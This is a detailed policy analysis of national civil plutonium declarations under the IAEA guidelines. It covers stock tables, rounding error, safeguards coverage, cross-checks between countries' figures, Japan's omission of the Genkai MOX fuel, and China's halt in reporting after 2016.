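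At the end of 2024, Britain had 140.9 tonnes of civil plutonium on its territory and none abroad. Of this, 24.1 tonnes was foreign-owned, so Britain owned 140.9 − 24.1 = 116.8 tonnes. France had 113.7 tonnes on its territory, of which 14.45 tonnes was foreign-owned, so it owned 99.25 tonnes. This excludes any French stock abroad, which France had declared as less than 50 kg a year earlier. Japan had 8.6 tonnes at home and 35.8 tonnes abroad, a total of 44.4 tonnes. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry association, puts about 21.7 tonnes of the overseas stock in Britain and 14.1 tonnes in France, where Japanese utilities had sent spent fuel for reprocessing.

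The amount of plutonium in a country is the better measure of what its government has to guard and could physically seize, while ownership shows whose plans will determine when the plutonium is used. Japan has a policy of holding no plutonium without a purpose. Counting only the 8.6 tonnes at home would be a poor test of that policy, because Japan owned four times as much in Europe.

The table gives both figures for the nine states, in tonnes. Most of the data come from IPFM's summary for the end of 2024. The Swiss ownership figure also includes 1 kg held abroad, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland's stockpile of nuclear fuel abroad shrinks*.

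| State | In the country | Owned | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Above zero, but under 0.05 on any line | No separate total | No foreign-owned plutonium |
| China | No declaration | No declaration | Last declared 0.0409 for the end of 2016 |
| France | 113.7 | 99.25 | 14.45 foreign-owned, nearly all Japanese |
| Germany | 0 | Not declared | IPFM believes its stock abroad is under 1 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 44.4 | 35.8 in Britain and France |
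| Russia | 66.1 | 66.1 | Ownership notes blank a year earlier |
| Switzerland | Under 0.002 | Under 0.003 | Reports more finely than the form requires |
| United Kingdom | 140.9 | 116.8 | 24.1 foreign-owned |
| United States | 49.4 | 49.4 | Surplus military plutonium |
| **Total** | **About 379** | **About 376** | |

The total of about 379 tonnes is the sum of the plutonium located in each country. Japan's 44.4 tonnes includes 35.8 tonnes in Britain and France, so adding Japan's figure to the plutonium in those two countries would count the 35.8 tonnes twice. Adding only what each country declares it owns avoids this, but gives about 376 tonnes because some owners do not declare their plutonium abroad. France and Britain together held 38.55 tonnes for foreign owners, 2.75 tonnes more than Japan declared there. Italy, which does not take part in the scheme, has 1.58 tonnes in Britain. Germany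 takes part but does not report its plutonium abroad, although note (ii) is meant for this.

The total held in the countries is the safer figure for the world's declared stock because it does not depend on every owner reporting. It is still less than the 430 tonnes that the panel regards as not directly available for weapons. The 40 tonnes of Russian plutonium outside the declarations and about 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium in India, which does not take part, account for nearly all of the difference. China adds nothing to the total because it no longer reports.

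Japan's Cabinet Office published the figures for the end of 2025 on 5 August 2026, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Japan still owned 44.4 tonnes, but the amount at home had risen from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes and the amount abroad had fallen from 35.8 to 34.5 tonnes. JAIF attributes the change to a shipment of MOX fuel from France for two reactors at the Takahama power station. The total did not change because no new MOX fuel was loaded into Japanese reactors that year and no further reprocessing took place for Japan in Europe. The shipment therefore raised the stock shown in lines 1 to 4 by 15 per cent, although Japan already owned the plutonium in it.

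Japan's Cabinet Office points out that it publishes more about the use and storage of the country's plutonium than the guidelines require. Its critics think this extra detail has become less useful. Matsukubo Hajime, writing in *Reference Material* for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group opposed to nuclear power, objects that the authorities no longer list the plutonium at each facility and stage of processing. Since the end-2022 release, they have combined the holdings of Japan's commercial reprocessing company and its state research agency. Both points can be true because Annex B requires so little detail that a government can cut back its reporting and still exceed the standard.

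### What rounding hides

Governments round the figures on Annex B to the nearest 100 kg, so an entry of 1.0 tonne can stand for anything from 950 to 1,050 kg. The maximum error of 50 kg in either direction is about six significant quantities of 8 kg each. Adding four separately rounded lines raises the maximum error to 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities. The actual error will usually be smaller, since some lines will have been rounded up and others down. If the errors are independent and evenly spread, the standard deviation is about 29 kg for one line and 58 kg for the sum of four.

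Rounding also affects comparisons between years. A line can show the same figure twice although the amount has changed by almost 100 kg, or move by 100 kg when the amount has barely changed. Both effects appear in Japan's figures for 2024. The Japanese government's more detailed reports show that the stock in Britain and France fell by about 40 kg during the year, or five significant quantities, but the rounded figure stayed at 35.8 tonnes. The stock in Japan fell by only 6 kg, according to Matsukubo, yet the rounded figure dropped from 8.7 to 8.6 tonnes.

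Neither change came from burning plutonium in a reactor. Matsukubo attributes most of the decrease to accounting write-offs and radioactive decay. Operators write off plutonium, such as that in high-level liquid waste, when they judge that they cannot recover it in the foreseeable future. About 12 per cent of reactor-grade plutonium is plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.35 years, so a tonne of newly separated plutonium loses nearly 6 kg to decay in its first year. Annex B records only the stock at the end of each year, so small changes are poor evidence of what a country has separated or used.

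Governments could report more precisely. France gives the foreign-owned part of its stock to the nearest 10 kg, and both France and Britain report their highly enriched uranium to the nearest kilogram, on forms they devised themselves. But mixing levels of precision can mislead. France's 99.25 tonnes looks exact to 10 kg, but it comes from subtracting 14.45 tonnes from a total rounded to the nearest 100 kg, so the true figure could be between about 99.2 and 99.3 tonnes.

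The loss of detail is proportionally small for large stocks. An error of 50 kg is less than 0.04 per cent of the plutonium in Britain, and readers can ignore it when judging whether that stock is growing or shrinking over a decade. But 50 kg could be the entire stock of a country that has just begun to separate plutonium.

Ordinary rounding on the form would turn anything below 50 kg into zero, so governments must report such amounts as "less than 50 kg". Belgium writes "not zero, but less than 50 kg", which makes it explicit that some plutonium is present. Readers still can't tell whether the amount is 1 kg or 49 kg. On Annex C, where governments round to the nearest tonne, the equivalent threshold is 500 kg, or more than 60 significant quantities.

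China's last declaration shows what the rule can conceal, because it gave the country's stock in tenths of a kilogram. The French version of the IAEA circular, *Communication reçue de la Chine* (2017), lists 40.9 kg on line 1 for the end of 2016, 25.4 kg in brackets for the year before, and zeros everywhere else. The increase of 15.5 kg was almost two significant quantities. Had China followed the standard form, both figures would have read "less than 50 kg", and the declaration would not have shown that the stock had grown by more than half.

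## Who checks the figures

Nobody verifies the declarations themselves, since governments asked the IAEA only to circulate them. Inspectors examine some of the plutonium they cover, but under other agreements and for other purposes. Outsiders can compare some entries with other published numbers. How far readers can trust a figure therefore depends on who owns the plutonium and what else governments have published about it.

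### How much of the plutonium is under safeguards

Of the roughly 379 tonnes declared for the end of 2024, IPFM counts about 146 tonnes as under IAEA or Euratom safeguards and 232 tonnes as outside them. IPFM classifies the plutonium by owner, so it counts Japanese plutonium in a British store as safeguarded, but not British plutonium.

| Owner | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| France | 99.25 |
| States without nuclear weapons: plutonium in Japan (8.6), France (14.45) and Britain (24.1) | 47.15 |
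| **Under IAEA or Euratom safeguards** | **146.4** |
| United Kingdom | 116.8 |
| Russia | 66.1 |
| United States | 49.4 |
| **Not under international safeguards** | **232.3** |
| **Total** | **378.7** |

The split is slightly uncertain. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in its 2025 update, counts about 3 tonnes of American plutonium as under IAEA safeguards, which would change the split to roughly 149 and 229 tonnes. The update's total of 165 tonnes under "international safeguards or monitoring" also includes 0.4 tonnes in India and about 15 tonnes of Russian weapon-grade plutonium that the United States is allowed to monitor under a 1997 agreement with Russia. Neither amount appears in the declarations, and the panel thinks the United States is unlikely to be inspecting the Russian material now.

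The three owners of the 232 tonnes have pledged not to use it for military purposes, but no international inspector checks whether they comply. Most of the American stock is probably still in weapon components, which are difficult to inspect without revealing how the weapons work. Russia's 1997 offer covered only former military plutonium.

Until Britain left Euratom, European Commission inspectors applied safeguards to civil plutonium in the country, whoever owned it. This was enough to meet the British government's 1997 intention to place all of it under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. The IAEA had its own access through a 1976 agreement with Britain and Euratom that implemented Britain's voluntary offer. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) describes that agreement.

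Britain left Euratom and the European Union in January 2020, and Euratom's inspections ended with the transition period that December. The ONR took over, but it is a national regulator, so its inspections do not count as international safeguards. A new voluntary-offer agreement allows the IAEA to select British civil facilities for inspection but does not require it to. If British-owned plutonium still counted as safeguarded, the safeguarded share of the declared stock would be about 70 per cent instead of 39 per cent.

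Even where safeguards apply, they support the declarations only indirectly. Inspectors check the accounts that a state or its operators submit under a safeguards agreement, and confidentiality rules prevent the IAEA from publishing those accounts alongside the state's declaration. A government that understated its stock in public would know that IAEA staff could notice, but would have no reason to expect them to correct the figure.

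### Checks that outsiders can make

The most useful public check is a mirror entry, a figure in one state's declaration that should match a figure in another's. For the end of 2024, Japan's national report listed 14,079 kg of Japanese plutonium in France and 21,713 kg in Britain. Subtracting Japan's and Italy's shares leaves about 0.4 tonnes of foreign-owned plutonium in France and 0.8 tonnes in Britain with no matching entry. Some of this plutonium may be German.

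Such gaps were once much larger. Tables from the Institute for Science and International Security show that France and Britain together held 53 tonnes of plutonium for foreign owners at the end of 2003. Japan's 35.2 tonnes abroad accounted for only two-thirds of that total. Germany had left both ownership notes blank every year since the scheme began.

The 2025 shipment of MOX fuel from France to Takahama shows how the check works. According to the Cabinet Office, Japan's plutonium stock in France fell by 1,291 kg, from 14,079 to 12,788 kg, while reactor sites in Japan received 1,283 kg. Radioactive decay could explain the 8 kg difference, since Japan's stock in Britain also fell by 20 kg although none of it was shipped to Japan. The figure France declares for foreign-owned plutonium should therefore fall by 1.29 tonnes, from 14.45 to about 13.16 tonnes, provided that no other foreign owner's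 stock changed.

This change would be hard to see in France's total stock, because French-owned plutonium had grown by 3 tonnes in the previous year alone. On the Japanese form, the line for finished fuel rose from 1.4 to 2.8 tonnes, slightly more than the shipment, mainly because the figures are rounded. The comparison is simpler because the fuel arrived before 31 December. For a cargo still at sea, Japan's English version of the shipment note covers plutonium that is *not* on lines 1 to 4, the opposite of the guidelines' wording. This may be only a translation error, but two governments following the different wordings could count the same cargo differently.

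If the French entry falls as expected, the two governments' figures will agree on a transfer of about 160 significant quantities. Japanese utilities presumably rely on the French operator's accounts for plutonium they have never handled, so the two figures would not be independent measurements. The comparison also does not test the figure of 99.25 tonnes for plutonium that France itself owns.

National reports that go beyond the guidelines give outsiders more to compare. Kyushu Electric Power's *各社のプルトニウム所有量（2024年4月1日時点）*, a table of Japanese utilities' holdings on 1 April 2024, lists 14,091 kg in France and 21,729 kg in Britain. The government's figures for the end of 2024 were 12 kg lower for France and 16 kg lower for Britain. To falsify its total, Japan would have to keep several sets of detailed figures consistent with one another.

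With enough detail, outsiders can explain most of a year's changes. In 2013 Japan's stock in Britain rose by 2,950 kg and its stock in France fell by 1,585 kg, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (2014). The Japan Times (2014) reported that reprocessing in Britain had added 2.3 tonnes. Japan had also acquired 650 kg of German plutonium there in a swap, which accounts for the rest of the British increase. Another 901 kg had gone from France to Takahama. If Japan gave up 650 kg in France as its half of the swap, 34 kg of the French decrease remains unexplained, which is small enough to be explained by decay and rounding. But the swap changed the ownership of 650 kg without moving any plutonium, and Germany published no matching entry.

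Comparing declarations from one year to the next can also explain a change. The United States declared 0.4 tonnes more for the end of 2016 than a year earlier, saying it had accepted plutonium from other countries. In its *2016 civilian plutonium reports submitted to IAEA*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials traced the increase to 331 kg from Japan, about 30 kg from Germany and 18 kg from Switzerland, a total of 379 kg. The Swiss entry had changed from "less than 50 kg" to "less than 2 kg", so nobody could have worked out the size of the shipment from the Swiss forms alone.

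These inferences can be wrong. Belgium had reported 900 kg of foreign-owned plutonium for 2014, so when it declared only small remnants for 2016, the panel assumed they were foreign-owned too. In its next declaration, Belgium reported the foreign-owned amount as zero.

Analysts can also use reprocessing records to estimate roughly how much plutonium a plant should have separated, based on how much spent fuel it treated and how long that fuel was in a reactor. Japan's Tokai plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium from 1,003 tonnes of fuel since 1977. In January 2003, Japanese government scientists reported that this was 206 kg less than it should have been, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The gap was about 3 per cent of the expected output, or nearly 26 significant quantities.

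The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that officials at first presumed 94 kg had dissolved into waste water without being measured. By April, the ministry attributed 106 kg to high-level radioactive waste and said it was difficult to estimate how much plutonium the fuel had originally contained. It denied that anyone had removed plutonium and said that the IAEA had endorsed its findings. The Japanese scientists had the plant's own records. An outsider estimating the output of a British or Russian plant would usually have less information and should expect an error at least as large.

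### The missing plutonium at Genkai

In 2014 one of these comparisons exposed an error in Japan's declarations. The error involved plutonium at Genkai 3, a reactor that Kyushu Electric Power operates in south-western Japan. During a routine shutdown in March 2011, workers loaded 16 fresh MOX assemblies containing 640 kg of plutonium. The reactor had not restarted when the Fukushima accident began on 11 March, and it stayed shut down. The fuel remained in the core, unirradiated, until workers moved it to a storage pool in March 2013.

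Japan left 640 kg of plutonium, or 80 significant quantities, out of its declarations for the end of 2011 and 2012. Its figure for unused plutonium at reactors fell from 2.2 to 1.6 tonnes in 2011, according to The Japan Times' *Japan failed to report 640 kg of nuclear fuel to IAEA* (2014).

Masafumi Takubo, a member of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, reported the discrepancy in Japan's plutonium figures on Kakujoho, a nuclear information website. The panel's *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014) then described it in English. Anyone could follow the reasoning from published shipment and loading records, which the panel compiled in *MOX fuel in Japan* (2014). At the end of 2010, Japan's power stations had about 1,600 kg of plutonium in fresh MOX fuel. In 2011 they received no new MOX fuel and irradiated none for the first time, so the amount should have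 stayed the same. The official figure for the end of 2011 was 959 kg, and the difference was almost exactly the amount in a reactor that had never restarted.

An official of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission defended the omission, saying the fuel was exempt because fuel inside a reactor is considered to be "being used". This is hard to reconcile with Annex B, whose third line covers plutonium in unirradiated MOX fuel "at reactor sites or elsewhere". Fuel in a core that has not started up is unirradiated and at a reactor site. The distinction mattered for two years at Genkai, though it would ordinarily have mattered little because a reactor usually starts soon after operators load it.

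The IAEA distinguished between safeguards and the voluntary declarations. Its spokesperson, Gill Tudor, confirmed that Japan had submitted all the information its safeguards agreement required, and that the Genkai fuel was under safeguards and had not been diverted. The agency could not comment on what belonged in the declarations "because it is up to those countries to decide". *Did Japan Violate its Safeguards Obligations through Failure to Report Plutonium?* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law that includes the statement, concluded that Japan had broken no legal obligation. In a comment on the post, Bob Kelley dismissed the declarations as a "feel-good agreement" and complained that the controversy had wrongly implied that the IAEA did not know about the fuel.

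Kelley was right about safeguards, but that makes the case more revealing about the declarations. The agency circulated two declarations that left out the Genkai fuel, even though it had information that covered the fuel. Even complete safeguards did not lead to a public correction, and an outsider had to find the error.

Japan included the 640 kg in its figures for the end of 2013. By then the fuel was out of the reactor, so the government could count it without admitting that its earlier definition had been wrong. The new declaration showed 3.1 tonnes in MOX fuel, with 1.6 tonnes in brackets for the previous year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan submitted its 2013 plutonium report to IAEA* (2014). Japan had not corrected the bracketed figure, so someone who read only the declaration would have seen an increase of 1.5 tonnes, although only 901 kg had arrived.

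Japan changed its definition of separated plutonium in stages. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's report for the end of 2014 still defined it as plutonium not yet loaded into a reactor, but added MOX fuel that operators had loaded and then removed unirradiated. Under that wording, fuel waiting in an idle core could have disappeared from the figures again. The report for 2025 explicitly includes unirradiated fuel inside reactors, and Japan has added the same clarification to its version of Annex B.

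Japan's declared total omitted 640 kg of plutonium because officials stopped counting it as unirradiated when it was loaded into a reactor, before it had been irradiated. This required no false measurements. Outsiders could find the omission because Japan's records listed shipments and loadings for each reactor. In a country that published only Annex B, the same choice would have looked like ordinary fuel use.

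### Honest errors in measurement

Some errors come from measurement. Operators cannot weigh every gram of plutonium stuck in pipes, mixed with scrap or dissolved in waste, so the amount they find in a physical inventory rarely matches their books. Accountants call the gap an inventory difference or, in older and international usage, material unaccounted for.

The largest published example comes from the American government's own plutonium, most of it military. In *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the US Department of Energy's 1996 plutonium history, the cumulative difference between 1944 and 1994 is 2.8 tonnes, equal to 350 significant quantities. The department's later accounts show how it fits into the balance:

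**111.4 tonnes acquired − 9.2 tonnes removed + 0.1 tonnes for classified transactions and rounding − 2.8 tonnes inventory difference = 99.5 tonnes in stock**

The difference was about 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium produced. The department attributed it to material left in equipment, imprecise measurements of mixed materials and waste, unmeasured spills, and recording mistakes. About 68 per cent of it arose before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were poorer, and the sites that processed the most plutonium had the largest differences. This pattern fits measurement error better than theft, though the department said it investigated every difference because it could not rule theft out in advance.

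Later work supported much of this explanation. In *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the US Department of Energy reduced the difference to 2.4 tonnes after workers recovered 0.3 tonnes while closing the Rocky Flats weapons plant and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford. It attributed 0.8 tonnes of the remaining 0.9-tonne difference at Rocky Flats to waste that the plant had sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. The government took decades, and had to dismantle the plant, to find that most of the missing Rocky Flats plutonium had probably gone into waste whose plutonium content the original records understated.

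Differences are much smaller when little plutonium is moving. Japan's accounts for 2025 show a shortfall of 3.2 kg at its reprocessing facilities and a surplus of 0.5 kg at its fuel fabrication facility. Each held nearly 4 tonnes, and neither processed a significant amount that year. A busy plant has more opportunities for error, so if someone removed a few kilograms, the discrepancy might look routine.

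A mismatch in the figures is not by itself evidence of cheating. A government might publish a wrong figure in good faith and discover the error only when it cleans out a plant. Unless the government also publishes the uncertainty in its figures, readers cannot tell whether a 100 kg discrepancy is large or small for the plants concerned.

### Which false declarations could be caught

The checks are better at finding some kinds of misstatement than others.

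| Misstatement | What could reveal it | Chance of public discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting plutonium held for a foreign owner | The owner's own figures | Good if the owner reports and the amount exceeds the rounding |
| Leaving out fuel through a narrow definition | Records of shipments and reactor loading | Good in Japan, poor where such records are secret |
| Understating a stock under comprehensive safeguards | The IAEA's confidential accounts | Uncertain, because inspectors could notice but could not publish |
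| Understating the output of a known, uninspected plant | Estimates from the fuel it has treated | Fair only for errors of more than a few per cent |
| Hiding the output of a secret plant | Intelligence or satellite images | Poor from published figures |
| Leaving an entry unchanged after removing plutonium from an uninspected store | An inspection of the store | Very poor |

An estimate of Britain's holdings with the same 3 per cent error as the one at Tokai could not distinguish the declared 140.9 tonnes from a figure about 4 tonnes (500 significant quantities) higher or lower. Mirror entries constrain the foreign-owned part, but nothing comparable exists for the 116.8 tonnes that Britain owns.

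An unchanged entry is even harder to check. Suppose one of the three governments outside international safeguards took a tonne of its own plutonium from a civil store for weapons and declared the same total as before. No foreign owner would notice a loss. The figure would match both the previous year's and estimates of past reprocessing, because the plant had separated that plutonium. Outsiders could detect the removal only through a leak or an inspector with access to the store.

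A government can also keep plutonium out of its declaration without making a false statement, because it decides which plutonium counts as civil. If it assigned newly separated plutonium to its weapons programme from the start, that plutonium would never appear in Annex B, and the civil total would still be correct.

Russia and the United States have little need to divert civil plutonium in secret. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that Russia has about 88 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them, and the United States about 38.4 tonnes. Britain has only about 3.2 tonnes, so even a small diversion from its civil stock would noticeably increase its military supply. There is no public evidence that Britain has done this, but since 2020 readers of its declarations have had to rely more on the British government's own accounting.

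## China's declarations and their end

China declared its civil plutonium stock for the end of each year from 1996 to 2016, sometimes late, and then stopped. It had very little to declare. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*, a set of national profiles, China first reported separated civil plutonium for the end of 2010. All its earlier declarations reported none, including those for 2008 and 2009, which the panel summarised in *China declared no civilian plutonium in 2008 and 2009*.

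The table shows the main steps, with the dates of China's notes from the IAEA's online index.

| Position at 31 December | Date of China's note | Separated civil plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 and 2009 | 21 December 2010 | None |
| 2010 | 27 June 2011 | 13.8 kg |
| 2011 | 5 September 2012 | 13.8 kg |
| 2012 | 6 September 2013 | 13.8 kg |
| 2015 | 28 August 2016 | 25.4 kg |
| 2016 | 18 September 2017 | 40.9 kg |
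| 2017 to 2024 | None by 2 March 2026 | No declaration |

The panel noted in *China's 2012 civilian plutonium declaration* that the stock had not changed in size or location for three years. All of it was in product stores at reprocessing plants. China also sent declarations for 2013 and 2014. By the end of 2015 the stock had grown by 11.6 kg, and it grew by another 15.5 kg in 2016.

The final figure of 40.9 kg was about five significant quantities. The panel estimates that China also has 2.9 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium in its military stock, give or take 0.6 tonnes. The declared civil stock was about 1.4 per cent of the military one, and much smaller than the uncertainty in the military estimate. When China stopped reporting, outsiders lost track of this small stock. More importantly, they could no longer follow it as China built plants that could make it much larger.

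### A late declaration or a lapse

The guidelines set no deadline, so no particular date makes a declaration overdue. The best available test of lateness is how long governments have taken in the past. From 2004 to 2008 China sent its figures by the middle of April each year. It then took almost two years to report its figure for the end of 2008, which it sent together with the one for 2009. Its figure for the end of 1999 had also been slow, arriving no earlier than September 2001. From 2011 to 2017 its notes were regular again, dated between late June and mid-September.

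Other nuclear-weapon states have also been slow. The United States took almost 20 months to send its figures for the end of 2017, and Russia took more than 15 months for the end of 2012. Britain did not submit its declaration for 2016 until February 2018, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. An observer in 2019 could still reasonably have thought China was only late.

That reading is no longer plausible. By 2 March 2026, when IPFM recorded that eight Chinese declarations were missing, the figure for the end of 2017 had been outstanding for more than eight years, over four times China's longest previous delay. No later Chinese declaration was known by early December 2026, although Japan's Cabinet Office had published Japan's figures for the end of 2025 in August. China reported as usual in 2017, although press reports often date the lapse to that year. The first declaration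 it missed was the one it would normally have sent in 2018.

A small stock is no reason to stop filing. Germany has reported no separated plutonium on its territory for five years in a row, and Switzerland has less than 2 kg, but both still file every year.

### The missing American report

The United States has missed declarations too. It sent none for the end of 2023, and the IAEA's index has no American circular for the end of 2019. Both times it resumed with the following year's figures. The declaration for 2024 supplied the missing total for 2023, but IPFM's summary gives no 2023 figure for American plutonium disposed of as waste, so it does not show how much of the 0.6 tonnes added between 2022 and 2024 was disposed of each year.

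For a time, outsiders could not easily tell the American and Chinese cases apart. On 7 March 2025, IPFM listed the American, British and Chinese declarations for 2023 as not submitted. Britain had already released its figures in the standard format, and the IAEA issued them as a circular that June. The United States never filed a separate declaration for 2023, and China had now missed seven in a row. IPFM could reuse the 2022 American figure because the stock had probably not changed. Assuming the same for China would be much riskier, because its stock had grown by 60 per cent in the last year it reported.

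The IAEA numbers each country's circulars in the order it issues them, whatever year they cover, so a missing year leaves no gap in the numbering. The American circular for the end of 2018 is number 22 in its series, and the one for the end of 2020 is number 23.

### Whether China withdrew

China does not appear to have announced a withdrawal. Its last entry in the IAEA's index is the declaration for 2016, and the index contains no note ending or suspending the policy. The guidelines have no withdrawal procedure, but China could have sent the other participants a note saying that it would no longer publish figures. It had sent a note in February 2007 to say that it would apply a revised paragraph on physical protection.

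China's 1997 note is still in effect, at least formally. The missing declarations are inconsistent with its promise to provide annual figures for unirradiated plutonium, but they do not violate any treaty.

The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) reproduces the covering note to China's last declaration, in which China's mission in Vienna says that it is sending the figures "in accordance with China's commitment under the Guidelines". The cover page of the IAEA's Chinese version uses the word 义务 (*yiwu*) for this commitment, which is closer to "obligation", but the difference matters little because the agency gives English as the original language. The English note shows that, as late as September 2017, Chinese diplomats were describing annual reporting as a commitment rather than a favour that China could withdraw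 whenever it liked.

The lapse also does not show that China has abandoned the rest of the guidelines. It may still apply their rules on storage, accounting and exports. In April 2026 the Chinese government restated that its nuclear exports must be used for peaceful purposes, kept under IAEA safeguards, and not passed on without China's consent. These conditions closely resemble the assurances that the guidelines require for plutonium, but the government did not mention the guidelines.

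### China's doctrine of voluntary transparency

That statement on exports comes from *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' national report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. The report also contains China's clearest recent statement on transparency. China claims to practise "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". It argues that transparency should increase trust between states, take account of each country's security, and "be implemented voluntarily in light of national conditions". It also warns that disclosing sensitive information can harm non-proliferation and nuclear security, and that "inappropriate transparency" can undermine strategic stability.

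The argument is mainly about nuclear forces. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia, and a weaker state has more to lose by telling an opponent exactly what it has. China therefore presents its intentions as the most important information, and calls its unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure of transparency". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues at the 3rd Session* (2025) says that transparency, reporting and accountability "cannot replace nuclear disarmament", for which the largest nuclear powers bear the main responsibility.

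This reasoning is harder to apply to civil plutonium, because a promise about when a government would use its weapons doesn't show how much plutonium it has separated from reactor fuel. The guidelines also already protect sensitive details, since governments need to report only national totals. China could argue that a civil total still has military significance because civil plutonium can be used in weapons, but it would then have to concede the connection between its civil and military programmes that worries its critics.

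The 2026 report has 97 numbered paragraphs, and none of them mentions plutonium, reprocessing, fast reactors or the 1997 guidelines. Some of the omissions are in places where a reader would expect to find these subjects:

- **Safeguards.** China says that it has offered 30 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The types it names include power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line, but no reprocessing plant.
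- **Weapon-usable material.** China describes converting one of its own research reactors, and others in Ghana and Nigeria, from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium. It has no corresponding passage on plutonium.
- **Advanced reactors.** The list covers a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, a small modular reactor and several fusion devices. It leaves out the fast reactors at Xiapu in Fujian province, although one of them had been running since 2023.
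- **Japan.** China condemns Japanese calls for nuclear weapons at length, but does not refer to the 44.4 tonnes of plutonium that Japan declares. Citing that figure might have drawn attention to the absence of a Chinese one.

The five nuclear-weapon states agreed only on common headings for these national reports, so China did not break a rule by omitting plutonium. China did give the number and capacity of its power reactors, and it described taking diplomats from nearly 20 countries to an abandoned nuclear site in Chongqing. It also cited its white papers as evidence of its openness, the latest being the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The omission looks deliberate given how much else the report covers, but China may simply have wanted to avoid a subject on which it had stopped reporting.

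### Why China may have stopped

No official explanation has been found in English or Chinese. In May 2021 a reporter asked the China Atomic Energy Authority, which is responsible for the declarations, why they had stopped. The authority did not respond, nor did the foreign ministry, the National Energy Administration or the industry ministry, according to Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery*. Any account of China's motives is therefore inferred from the timing and from China's behaviour elsewhere.

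China's declarations may have stopped because officials moved, or because it became unclear which agency was responsible for a minor annual form. China's record gives this some support, since it twice let declarations accumulate and then sent several years' figures at about the same time. The United States has also skipped years without any obvious motive. But there is no public evidence of a reorganisation that interrupted the reporting, and the form is only about a page long. Neglect could explain one or two missing years, but it is a poor explanation for eight, particularly as journalists had asked the responsible agency about them.

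**Worsening relations.** Gregory Kulacki, a nuclear policy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Al Jazeera that the United States bore much of the blame for China's silence. In his view, the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 destroyed any real Chinese interest in substantive arms control talks. But China went on declaring its plutonium for another 15 years. The deterioration in relations under President Trump from 2017 fits the timing better, but China kept up other nuclear contacts with the United States, and reports that the two countries had held 39 consultations on their joint nuclear security centre by the end of 2025. Political hostility may have made China less willing to report, but it has not stopped Russia, which still declares its civil plutonium despite far worse relations with most of the other participants.

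One possible explanation is that China regarded the declarations as a voluntary measure that it could suspend when circumstances changed, so it needed no special reason to stop. The doctrine in its 2026 report supports this explanation, as does the absence of any penalty in the guidelines. But no Chinese official is known to have applied the doctrine to the plutonium declarations. Ending an established report is also partly at odds with the doctrine, because China says that nuclear-weapon states should "increase transparency on an incremental and voluntary basis". At most, this explains why China felt free to stop, but not why it did so after 2017 rather than ten years earlier.

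China discloses little about several parts of its nuclear industry. Its second large breeder reactor probably started trial operation in autumn 2026 without an official announcement, according to the nuclear policy researcher Hui Zhang in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (2026). China also publishes no official figure for its uranium enrichment capacity, so Zhang estimated it in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* (2026) from satellite images, Chinese publications and conversations with Chinese experts, and concluded that it had roughly doubled since 2020.

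An annual plutonium total would disclose something about these plants even though they aren't named in it. In a country with few reprocessing plants and little use of plutonium fuel, the yearly increase in the stock is close to the amount the plants have separated. Readers could use it to judge whether a new plant was working and how well. The weakness of this explanation is that China could have started rounding its figures instead, as the standard form allows. Rounding would have kept its small stock vague for some time without departing from its commitment, though it would have been less useful once a large plant was producing hundreds of kilograms a year.

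China may have stopped declaring its civil plutonium to keep a military option open. Breeder reactors can produce weapon-grade plutonium as well as electricity. If China declared that plutonium as civil and later moved it to weapons, it would have to show a fall in its stock or publish a false figure. Declaring nothing avoids both problems. The timing is suggestive, since construction of the first Xiapu reactor began in 2017 and China first missed a declaration the following year. Frank von Hippel, the Princeton physicist, told Al Jazeera that the reactors "may be dual-purpose", partly because breeders had been so expensive as a source of electricity elsewhere. A paper he co-wrote put the potential output at enough plutonium for 1,270 weapons by 2030. Ford (2021), in *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile*, described this as a "breakout" capability, meaning that China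 could expand its arsenal quickly if it redirected the material.

The US Department of Defense thinks China may need more plutonium to go beyond 1,000 warheads, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* calls that assessment uncertain because so little is known about the existing stock. At 4 kg per warhead, the estimated 2.9 tonnes would be enough for 725 warheads, compared with the 600 that the International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks China has. To make 1,000, China would have to use no more than 2.9 kg in each. That limit would be 2.3 kg if the stock is at the bottom of the panel's range and 3.5 kg if it is at the top. Without knowing Chinese warhead designs, outsiders cannot say whether China needs to produce more.

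There are also reasons to doubt that China stopped its declarations for this reason. In 2018 China had no plutonium from the Xiapu reactors to conceal, because the first did not start until 2023. Zhang adds that Russia's terms for supplying fuel and technology rule out military use of the material the reactors produce. These terms are only a legal barrier, but breaking them would put China in dispute with its fuel supplier. Most importantly, China could have continued its declarations and still kept a military option by assigning new plutonium to the weapons programme from the start.

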